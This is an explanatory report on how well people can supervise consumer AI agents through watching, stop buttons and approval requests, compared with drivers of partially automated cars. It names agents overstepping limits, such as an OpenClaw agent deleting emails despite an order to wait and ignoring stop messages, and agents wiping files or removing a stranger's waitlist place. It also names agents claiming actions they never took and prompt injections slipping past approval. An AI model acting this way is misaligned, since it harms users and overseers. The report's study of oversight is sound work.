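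*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they run, because reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors. The experiment with silent errors supports the claim about reviewing outputs. But the interviews suggest that people are unlikely to supervise agents as they run, since even developers who understood the risks seldom did.

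### Mistakes that are hard to see

Some mistakes are much easier to notice than others. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and found 4,367 that described an agent failing to do a task the way its user expected. They sorted the failures into 23 types. The most common was continuing to run without making progress (15% of the reported failures), followed by ignoring an explicit instruction (13%), departing from the expected course or an agreed plan (12%) and reporting actions the agent had never taken (10%).

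The researchers then asked 73 experienced users to rate how serious each type of failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Each person rated five types. They tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice. The correlation between the rankings for seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean that one ranking was the exact reverse of the other. The failures they rated as both serious and hard to notice included an agent bypassing a security control, taking a consequential step without asking, and claiming to have done something it had not done.

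These ratings are opinions about how noticeable each type of failure is, not measured detection rates, and only 14 to 17 people rated each type. People may also consider a failure serious partly because it is hidden. Still, the result fits how agents work. A user sees flattery or a needless question in the chat, but would see an agent pass private data to another company only by inspecting the details of its actions, if at all. Only one of the 14 people who rated that kind of exposure reported experiencing it. It may be rare, or others may not have found out that it happened to them.

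Experience seems to be of limited help in deciding what to look for. When Mittal and colleagues began their survey by asking participants to describe a time an agent had let them down, only half described a specific failure of this kind. After participants had read concrete scenarios, each of the 23 types was familiar to at least one of them from experience. For example, 13 of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery had encountered it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. About three-quarters of the participants worked in software engineering or research, so a newcomer whom the terms require to provide "appropriate" oversight would have even less experience to draw on.

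### How much watching would be enough?

Even a user who catches most harmful actions may still miss one when an agent takes several. If the user catches each harmful action with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of missing at least one of *n* is 1 − *pⁿ*. With a detection rate of 0.8 and three harmful actions, this is 1 − 0.512, or about 49%. The bottom row of the table uses the detection rate from the experiment with silent errors.

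| Chance of catching each harmful action | One harmful action | Three | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 80% | 20% | 49% | 89% |
| 45% | 55% | 91% | More than 99% |

To catch all three harmful actions 90% of the time, the user would have to catch each one about 97% of the time.

Mistakes are often linked, which can help the user notice them. If the agent books a flight, a hotel and a car for the same wrong week, the parent needs to notice only one mistake to find the others. If the parent has an independent 80% chance of noticing each one, they would miss all three less than 1% of the time. But they might notice the mistake only in the car booking, after the agent has bought the flight. And if the parent also has the wrong week in mind, the chances aren't independent, because they will miss the second and third mistakes for the same reason they missed the first.

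Watching also takes time. Google allows AI Ultra subscribers 200 tasks a day, which would take 6 hours and 40 minutes to watch at two minutes per task. An AI Pro subscriber who used all 20 daily tasks would need 40 minutes a day, or about 20 hours a month. At $20 an hour, that time is worth about $400, far more than a typical subscription costs.

Sensible users would watch only the tasks that matter. If five of the 20 tasks involve money, watching each for two minutes would take ten minutes a day, which many people could manage. But they wouldn't be watching if a prompt injection occurred during one of the other 15.

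### Why a more reliable agent can be harder to supervise

According to research summarised in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people who monitor automated systems become more complacent and detect a smaller share of failures as the systems become more reliable. Even with less reliable systems, they do worse than people who do the task by hand.

Signal detection theory can explain missed signals without assuming carelessness. Whether a person reports a signal depends on their sensitivity, which is how well they can tell a signal from everything else, and their criterion, which is how much evidence they want before reporting one. In many vigilance experiments, sensitivity hardly fell, and people missed more signals because they had adopted a stricter criterion, perhaps after learning how rare the signals were.

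Suppose something looks odd to a user in 80% of an agent's wrong actions and 5% of its correct ones. If one action in ten is wrong, the user will have 80 justified doubts and 45 unjustified ones over 1,000 actions, so most doubts will be worth following up. If only one action in 1,000 is wrong, the user will have about 50 unjustified doubts and, on average, 0.8 justified ones, and would have to check about 63 doubts to find one error. If each two-minute check takes 67 cents' worth of time, the cost of finding an error rises from about $1 to $42. That is still worthwhile for flights costing $1,140, but not for $15 worth of groceries. In practice, few people will do this calculation for each purchase, and they will stop checking as they get used to finding nothing.

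A reliable agent also gives people fewer reminders that it can fail. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence about how fast the effect of a visible failure fades. It fits the researchers' earlier interviews, though. One person said they became more careful after an AI system cited an article that did not exist, and another said they stopped checking once the system seemed to be doing a good job.

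Bainbridge observed that operators who stop doing a job lose the knowledge they need to judge the work or take it over, so the most successful automated systems may require the most operator training. A person who has let an agent book every trip for three years may no longer remember which fares allow changes.

An agent that makes fewer errors often causes less total harm, even if its user catches a smaller share of them. Suppose an old agent makes ten harmful errors in 1,000 tasks and its user misses 20% of them, so two get through. A new agent makes only one such error in 1,000 tasks, but its user has largely stopped looking and misses 90% of such errors. On average 0.9 errors get through, less than half as many as before. Even a user who never looked would be better off with the new agent, because only one error would get through.

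A smaller improvement could let more errors through. If the new agent made five errors instead of ten, but the user's miss rate rose from 20% to 50%, the user would miss 2.5 errors instead of two. The missed errors may also do more damage, because people trust better agents with bigger tasks. Between January 2025 and June 2026, failures to follow instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21% of the failures in the Reddit posts, while the share of complaints about agents that wasted resources or stopped at the wrong time rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that users may have begun to delegate larger and more complex tasks. If the average damage per error tripled, the 0.9 missed errors from the tenfold better agent would do more damage than the old agent's two.

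So the reply gives people a good reason to prefer a reliable agent, but it doesn't support making users responsible for monitoring it. With the old agent, the user prevented eight errors out of ten, and so could fulfil the duty to monitor in the sense of preventing most of the harm it was meant to prevent. With the new agent, the user prevents only one error in ten. The user is safer, but the provider has a weaker argument for blaming the user for a missed error than it had with the old agent.

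## Can users stop an agent before the harm is done?

To prevent the harm, a user has to notice something odd, work out what is wrong, decide to intervene and reach the control, and the agent then has to halt. All five steps have to fit between the first visible sign of the mistake and the action that cannot be undone.

### Forty-five seconds to stop a booking

*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed agents on desktop tasks. On its low reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 90 seconds per task and worked in about six batches of actions, or one every 15 seconds. The model spent most of that time working out what to do next. The software needed only two or three seconds to carry out each batch and return a new screenshot.

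Suppose the agent booking the family's flights enters 5 April on the airline's site after 30 seconds. At 75 seconds, it fills in the card number and clicks "Buy" without asking for approval, so the parent has 45 seconds to stop it. The times for the human steps in this table are guesses.

| Step | Parent watching | Agent in the background |
|---|---|---|
| Notice "5 April" | 5 seconds | 10 minutes, when the parent next looks |
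| Open the school's final notice and see that the week is wrong | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Decide to stop | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Reach the control | 2 seconds | 10 seconds, including finding the right tab |
| Agent halts | 3 seconds | Already finished |
| **Total** | **23 seconds** | **More than 10 minutes** |
| **Time available** | **45 seconds** | **45 seconds** |

The watching parent succeeds with 22 seconds to spare, but would fail if they looked away for half a minute at the wrong moment. A parent who glanced at the screen every two minutes would look within the necessary 22 seconds less than one time in five.

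Pausing the agent before opening the school's notice is safer, because it cuts the 23 seconds to 13. But most doubts about a reliable agent are unjustified, so people who pause at every doubt may soon give up the habit.

People can usually click fast enough to stop an agent. In the games in *Realtime-Bench* (2026), they acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while agents took 2.9 to 11.1 seconds between actions. But on web tasks, people succeeded only 7% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-6 Astra, possibly because they needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules. A parent is therefore more likely to lose time working out whether the date is wrong than clicking the stop button.

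Agents used to be slower, which gave users more time to step in. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) reported that agents could take tens of minutes over tasks that people finish in a few. If the booking above had taken twenty minutes, with every step proportionally longer, the parent would have had ten minutes to step in. But a parent is more likely to watch for 90 seconds than for twenty minutes. On a more difficult set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra still needed about 15 minutes per task.

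How long a user has to stop an agent also depends on the design of the agent and the website. If an agent picks the dates and pays in the same batch of actions, the parent has almost no time to step in. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited GPT-6 Astra to one action per response, on a higher reasoning setting, its score stayed the same but its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds. Website design may instead reduce the time users have. *Building the Web for Agents* (2025) describes an interface that lets an agent do in one step what would otherwise take many clicks. If an airline offered this for bookings, an agent could choose the wrong date and buy the ticket in the same step.

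### Before and after the irreversible step

A stop button prevents harm only if the user presses it before the agent does something irreversible. If the user stops the agent while it is writing an email or filling a shopping basket, no harm has been done yet. Once the agent has sent the email, bought a non-refundable ticket or given private data to a stranger, stopping it only prevents further harm.

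It is not always obvious whether an agent's next action can be undone. Deleting a file is usually reversible because the file goes to a recycle bin, but some commands skip the bin. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose Google Antigravity agent used such a command while clearing one project's temporary files and wiped an entire drive partition. Attempts to recover the files largely failed. A data leak can look even more harmless, since an agent can leak data just by opening a web address that contains it.

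*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer reversible actions, such as saving drafts, doing dry runs and moving files to a recycle bin. This gives a slow user more time to respond, whereas a faster stop button only helps someone who is already watching.

Stopping an agent halfway can also leave the user worse off than letting it finish or never starting it. Suppose the family already has tickets for the trip the parent asked the agent to rebook. If the agent cancels the old flights first and the parent stops it there, the family has no flights, and fares may have gone up. If it buys the new flights first, stopping it leaves the family with two sets of tickets, which costs more for now but keeps their seats. A parent who sees a wrong date and has ten seconds to act may not know which order the agent chose.

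Taking over can be better than stopping in such cases. In Google's auto browse, the user can click "Stop" or close the tab, or can click "Take over task", complete some steps by hand and give the task back. But someone who takes over halfway has to work out what the agent has already done.

### When people step in

The best evidence on how people interrupt web agents comes from *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 20 people to complete 20 tasks each with an agent in their own browser. Ten of the tasks were the same for everyone, and participants chose the other ten. The agent highlighted each action before taking it, and the user could let it continue, pause it or take over at any time. On the shared tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps in 93 seconds and the user took 1.6 steps in 24 seconds.

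Participants stepped in for three main reasons:

- **The agent had made an error or was stuck.** For example, it chose a location filter before it had finished searching for a product.
- **The agent was not doing what they wanted.** Sometimes it ignored a requirement, such as a price limit. In other cases the participant had never stated the preference, and only thought to mention a brand of toothpaste after seeing what the agent was doing.
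- **The website was too difficult for the agent.** Participants helped with menus and captchas, and some took over in advance to prevent a mistake, especially an unrecoverable one.

People who leave an agent running in the background may not realise their instructions were incomplete until it has bought the wrong brand of toothpaste. The participants who took over in advance did so especially on tasks they had already had to repeat because of errors. The parent is booking this trip for the first time, so has no earlier errors to go by.

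Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups by how often they intervened, how much they did, when they did it, and whether they gave control back:

| Group | How often they stepped in | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely | No typical point | The agent finished most tasks alone |
| Takeover | Infrequently | Late | The user usually finished the task |
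| Hands-on | Often | Relatively late | The user and agent took turns |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | The agent usually got control back |

Late interventions did little harm in this study because most tasks were searches, which left nothing to undo. In a booking, the payment also comes late, so a user with a takeover style might step in just before or just after it. The study did not measure how often people intervened in time to prevent damage. Conditions were also favourable, because the participants were in their twenties, knew about agents, and watched one that showed each action before taking it.

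If an agent could predict when its user would want to step in, it could pause at that moment, and the user would not have to watch. Guo and colleagues trained models to do this and tested them on 251 steps, at 37 of which a user had intervened. Their best model was right about 85.3% of the steps, the same score as a model that always predicts no intervention. It identified only 8 of the 37 interventions, and half of the interventions it predicted did not happen. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 21 of the 37 when given examples and time to reason, but nearly four in five of the interventions it predicted did not happen.

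Users still liked an agent that paused when a model expected them to intervene. The sixteen people who tried it rated it 36.8% higher on average than the earlier agent. The ratings reflected their opinions about effort, control and speed, not the number of mistakes prevented. Newer models may predict interventions better, but a model trained on the moments when people stepped in won't learn to pause at the mistakes they overlooked.

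### Which agents have a stop control?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of 30 widely used agents. Four others had no documented way to stop them, even though they carry out tasks autonomously: Alibaba MobileAgent and three business products (HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n). On some business platforms, the only option is to stop every agent at once or withdraw the agent from use.

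Consumers are more likely to find that a browser agent gives them no easy way to step in or redirect it once a task has started. Staufer and colleagues found this problem in Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet. ChatGPT Agent had a "watch mode" that required users to supervise sensitive tasks, and four other products offered some form of live oversight.

These findings describe products at the end of 2025, before Meta launched Muse and OpenAI launched dots. They come from public documents and demonstrations. The researchers did not test whether, or how quickly, an agent halts after the user presses the stop button.

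### When stopping fails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing until told. The agent started deleting email anyway. It was running on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers and can control through a messaging app.

Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, reproduced Yue's post with a description of the chat. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing, then told it "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept going, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails, according to Wang and colleagues, or hundreds, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

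Wang and colleagues describe the deletion as irreversible, but Yue does not in the post. One of the agent's commands referred to moving messages to the trash, where Gmail users can normally recover them for 30 days, so fewer messages may have been permanently lost than were deleted.

Yue said the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limited memory. The instruction to wait was lost as a result. Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue had first tested the agent on a small inbox, where it worked well, and called the episode a "rookie mistake". SpaceXSI's terms make users responsible for testing, but a test like Yue's would not have revealed this fault.

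The messages to stop probably failed for the simpler reason that they were not among the exact phrases that end an OpenClaw run. OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list in version 2026.2.24, shortly after Yue's post, so the earlier version presumably treated them as ordinary messages, though a bare "stop" might have worked.

The current list is much longer, but the phrase must still be the whole message. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, other messages sent during a run normally just steer the agent the next time the model responds, so someone who writes "please stop deleting my emails" would be relying on the model to obey. Users also have to ask the agent separately to end some background processes. In a September version described in OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026), some interrupted tasks resume after a restart,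 so even restarting may not stop them permanently.

Yue did almost everything a supervision clause could require, taking about a minute to notice the problem, understand it and order the agent to stop; only the control failed. The case is weaker evidence about dots or auto browse, since OpenClaw appeals to people who like to experiment and Google provides a stop button. Still, few consumers know as much about agents as Yue does, and most would expect an agent to stop when told to in plain English.

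In two other consumer cases described by Wang and colleagues, the user had no chance to stop the agent. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an earlier agent, to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Another user asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photos disappeared.

In August, Willison (2026) quoted an OpenClaw agent that had found a security flaw in an Australian gym's booking site. The agent tested the flaw by removing the first person on a waiting list, then told its user, who had moved up from fourth place to third. When asked to undo the removal, it reported that it could not. The person who lost the place had never used the agent, so had no way to stop it.

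Wang and colleagues drew these cases from 695 incidents in two public databases, 242 of which involved a highly autonomous agent. In 54 of the 242, someone could see the failure but had no real opportunity to stop it before it took effect. In 17, an attempt to stop the agent or hand control to a person failed, and in 20, the people affected could not repair the damage. An incident could fall into more than one group. The databases rely largely on news reports and include business systems, so they don't show how often consumers have these problems. But if the pattern is at all typical, a more reliable stop button would help in fewer cases than a delay before the irreversible step.

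## Do approval requests let users check that the agent does what they meant?

When an agent asks for approval, it waits before a risky step, so the user does not have to be watching at the right moment or find a stop button within seconds. Google designed auto browse to ask for confirmation before it sends a message, submits a web form, schedules an event or opens a site with highly sensitive financial or health data. It may also ask the user to take over for the last step of a payment. But a pause prevents harm only if the user can tell from the request that something is wrong.

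### Three questions behind one click

Suppose the agent that is rebooking the family's trip asks the parent before it pays. The request names the airline, gives the dates as 5 to 11 April and the price as $1,140, and warns that the tickets are non-refundable. All of this is accurate. A parent who clicks "Approve" could be answering any of three questions:

| Question | What the parent has to compare | Answer |
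|---|---|---|
| Is this action allowed? | The request with the permission to buy flights for under $1,200 | Yes |
| Is it correct? | The request with the dates, price and conditions on the airline's page | Yes |
| Is it what I meant? | The dates with the school's final notice | No |

The parent can tell from the request alone that the purchase is allowed, and can confirm the details by glancing at the airline's page. But the parent can find out that the week is wrong only by remembering or looking up a message that the request doesn't mention. The request would have been more useful if it had given the source of the dates, because the words "from the school's draft calendar" might have made the parent check them again.

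People often judge a request by whether it fits the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners who use agents, and 67.3% of the 107 who answered questions about permissions were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. This rule of thumb would catch an agent that asks to read bank statements while booking a flight. It wouldn't catch a booking for the wrong week, because buying flights for 5 April fits the task.

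Companies that build agents have the same difficulty. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an example, adapted from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent, in which a user asked the agent to "cancel my job" and it tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else. Anthropic also tested an automated reviewer on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, and the reviewer let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

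### What the request leaves out

An approval request usually describes the agent's next step, but the mistake may lie in an earlier one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The request looks fine because the user expects that recipient and the file name is ordinary, but approving it would send the raw rows the user wanted to withhold.

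The researchers showed requests like this to 80 volunteers. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions, and used one of four interfaces:

| What the interface showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The description and the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
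| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated directly above the buttons | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Better information more than halved the share of bad requests that people approved, but decisions took twice as long and people refused a few more good requests. The last interface's advantage over the log may be due to chance, since only 20 people used each one. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with each interface.

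A request can also describe the next step without showing its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and attributes 31 of them partly to uninformative requests, which showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, someone who approves a routine-looking command to run a script also approves whatever the script contains. Consumer agents tend to ask in plain language, but a request like "Submit this form?" may be just as uninformative.

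### Getting used to warnings

Browsers were interrupting people with security messages long before agents were. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about SSL, which secures the connection to a website. The researchers concluded that warnings can work, contrary to the popular belief that everybody ignores them.

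However, users clicked through as many as 70.2% of Chrome's SSL warnings, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Bitdefender's *Users more aware of browser security warnings study finds*. The researchers took this high rate as a sign that a warning's design matters a great deal. These warnings also advise people not to continue, whereas an agent asks for permission to do something the user probably wants.

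Consent dialogs are a closer comparison. According to Hossain and colleagues, a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell found that people accept a dialog by rule of thumb when it resembles familiar boilerplate.

One reason is habituation, the weakening of a response to something repeated. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues used brain scans to study this effect with security warnings (*Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, 2020). *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of the research, describes a brain-imaging experiment in which activity in visual areas dropped significantly by the second viewing. In another study it covers, the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 seconds within three exposures.

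An agent's approval requests keep the same layout while the dates, recipients and amounts change, so a user who has learned to recognise the box may stop reading the details that matter. *When information security depends on font size* points out that habituation can even affect how people respond to a warning they have never seen, if it looks like a familiar notification. Users are therefore likely to read a request to delete a mailbox less carefully if it appears in the same kind of box as a request to open a web page.

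### How often users approve an agent's requests

The best usage data come from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of approval requests. By August, the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected plans much more often, turning down 39% of those Claude presented for approval.

Many users switch off some or all of the requests. Anthropic found that 62% had ever bypassed permissions or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. Users of other companies' agents may not have a better option. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) found that commercial agents often offer only one alternative to repeated requests, an automated reviewer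 that users can control little or not at all.

People also supervise differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. The share of turns (the work Claude does between starting and stopping) that users interrupted also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. It acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. The data do not show how often these interruptions came in time to prevent harm.

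Most of this evidence is about developers, who can usually test and undo an agent's work more easily than a consumer can. Anthropic describes Claude Code as overwhelmingly a tool for software engineering. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that people in software-related jobs were the largest group among users whose occupation the company could infer, though business, design and management were also well represented.

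Developers describe themselves as more careful than you might expect from the approval rates. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

### Why a high approval rate proves little

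If most requests are fine, even a perfect reviewer will approve nearly all of them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which five are bad:

| What the user does | Requests approved | Bad requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses only the five bad requests | 99.5% | 5 |
| Refuses the five bad requests and 25 good ones | 97% | 5 |
| Refuses 3% of requests at random | 97% | 0.15 on average |

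The perfect reviewer approves a larger share of requests than Claude Code's users do. The user who refuses at random has the same approval rate as a cautious user who catches every bad request, but has about an 86% chance of approving all five bad requests. To tell these users apart, researchers need to measure how often people approve requests known to be bad.

Anthropic measured this with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. Once per session, it replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. At the overall rate, a user would refuse an average of 0.68 of the five bad requests in the table, and at the 5% rate, 0.25.

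Anthropic published this result to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Some of the decline over a session may also have occurred because people who click quickly get through more requests, and so make up more of the later responses. But the commands were openly dangerous, which made them easier to recognize as wrong than a date like "5 April".

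The most relevant experiment for consumers is in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the task required. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40.3% of the time.

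Thirty of them let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would mind. But about a third let it buy a $25 lounge pass, add $12 of travel insurance, read private messages, read recent bank transactions or permanently delete an old work timesheet. Seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

Some of these approvals may have been deliberate. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task did not call for it, so a participant who liked the idea of travel insurance could have knowingly approved it. The comparison with Anthropic's testers also does not show that consumers are more careful than coders, because more than a third of the requests Yan's participants saw were bad, while the testers saw one bad request in an entire session.

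Participants still approved overreach when they were asked less often. For another group in Yan's experiment, an automated reviewer allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. These participants approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions. Fatigue is unlikely to explain much of this, because the study took about 11 minutes. Participants may have considered only whether an action seemed useful, not whether it was part of the task.

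### What careful reading cannot reveal

Even a user who reads every request closely may miss a prompt injection, because the injected text can be invisible to someone who opens the page to check.

Sometimes the request reveals a problem, for example by naming a recipient the user doesn't know. In the example by Hossain and colleagues, an instruction planted in a supplier's note led the agent to copy the raw invoice rows, but the agent then asked to send an ordinary file to the right person. The user would have to know how the agent had made the file to see the problem.

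The agent's description of the action may also be wrong. Suppose the basket contains flights for 5 April, but the agent writes "12 to 18 April" in its request. A careful parent sees that those dates match the school's final notice and approves the wrong flights. The parent could catch the error only by checking the airline's page, and if they have to do that for every purchase, the agent's summary is of little use.

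Users report discrepancies of this kind. In one post collected by Mittal and colleagues, a user complains that the agent "quietly does something else" after the user approves its plan. Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 practitioners, and 62.6% had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed.

Anthropic says its software removes Claude's messages from the record before an automated reviewer sees it, so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. The reviewer sees only what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to do. A consumer who receives a one-sentence approval request may have little to go on except the agent's account.

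The best interface in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took its facts from a separate record of the agent's actions, which makes a false description less likely. But the researchers warn that a confident summary based on an incomplete record could itself lead to automation bias. They did not test whether people would notice a wrong summary.

### Users who have not decided yet

Intent verification also assumes that users know what they want before they see it, which they often don't. The participants who preferred a particular toothpaste thought of it only when the agent was about to choose another brand. In a sample of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that when the agent stopped on its own, 35% of the stops were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Of the users' interruptions, 5% were to change the requirements mid-task.

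People's views can also shift within minutes. Yan asked participants in advance how they would want an agent to handle certain actions. Some participants then decided on every action themselves, and the outcomes matched their earlier answers only about 75% of the time. Some mismatches may have been careless clicks, but others were probably changes of mind.

A third group in the experiment could set rules beforehand for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140. When overreach actions covered by the "ask" rules came up, participants approved 66.8% of them. Deciding later gave them more information about each action but did not make them more likely to refuse it.

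The request may also involve preferences that the parent hasn't considered before. Suppose the agent gets the week right and proposes a flight at 6 am. The parent, who never mentioned departure times, sees a good price and approves. Later, while setting an alarm for 3 am, the parent realises that a noon flight would have been worth another $60. The agent had permission to buy the ticket, described it accurately and followed every instruction, so the request contained no error for the parent to catch.

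## What happened when drivers were told to supervise their cars?

Carmakers required ordinary people to supervise machines years before AI companies did. Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and similar systems steer the car and control its speed, while the driver has to watch the road and correct the system's mistakes. Millions of people have driven cars with these systems, making this the largest real-world test of whether consumers can supervise a machine that usually works.

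SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (fully self-driving). Autopilot and BlueCruise are Level 2 systems, which require the driver to watch constantly and step in when needed, even if the car gives no warning. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals them to.

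Watching Gemini make a purchase in auto browse resembles Level 2. Letting a dot work overnight and answering its approval requests looks more like Level 3. But a Level 3 car has to detect when the driver is needed and alert them in time, while OpenAI does not promise that a dot will alert the user whenever it is about to make a mistake.

### A month with a car that steers itself

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to film volunteers over a month of driving. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) describes ten people who drove a Volvo with a Level 2 system. At first they were about as attentive with the system as without it. After a month, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone,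 and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. (These are corrected figures, which IIHS published after finding errors in how it had coded the video.)

Ten people are a small sample, but a later study of 29 Volvo drivers also found more distraction with the system than without it, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). With the system on, one group spent more than 30% of its time eating, grooming, using electronics or doing something similar. This group did a lot of highway driving and was distracted from the start. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* suggests this may be because these drivers drove mostly where the system works well.

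IIHS also studied 14 people who were new to Autopilot. At the time, Teslas checked for attention by sensing whether the driver was turning the wheel slightly. In about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. About half came when the driver had a hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough.

Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to answer a reminder before it escalated. But they also looked away and did other things more often in the seconds around each warning, so they had not become more attentive. A click on "Approve" has the same weakness as a nudge of the wheel, because it shows that the parent responded but not that they compared the dates with the school's notice.

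### How quickly can a driver take over?

People can usually act fast once something prompts them. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. The averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers were slower if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road, and faster if the situation was urgent.

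Drivers take longer to resume control when nothing is urgent. In a simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), the median driver took about 4.6 seconds after watching the road and 6.1 seconds after reading, and the slowest takeovers lasted more than 20 seconds. International rules for Level 3 lane-keeping systems normally allow the driver at least ten seconds to take over before the car starts to stop itself.

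Real drivers may do worse than these averages suggest. Many of the experiments timed how soon people touched the controls, not how soon they understood what was happening. Most also gave people a signal to take over, but a Level 2 driver may get no signal.

### Crashes that an attentive driver could have avoided

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, closed its main investigation of Autopilot in April 2024. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient data or the other driver being at fault. The remaining 467 included 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died.

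In 211 of the 467 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In another 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or slippery road. In the remaining 111, the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the results:

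| Time for which an attentive driver could have seen the hazard | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react, nearly twice the average takeover time. But in 82% of the 135 crashes with usable data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. The problem for most of them was evidently inattention rather than slow reactions.

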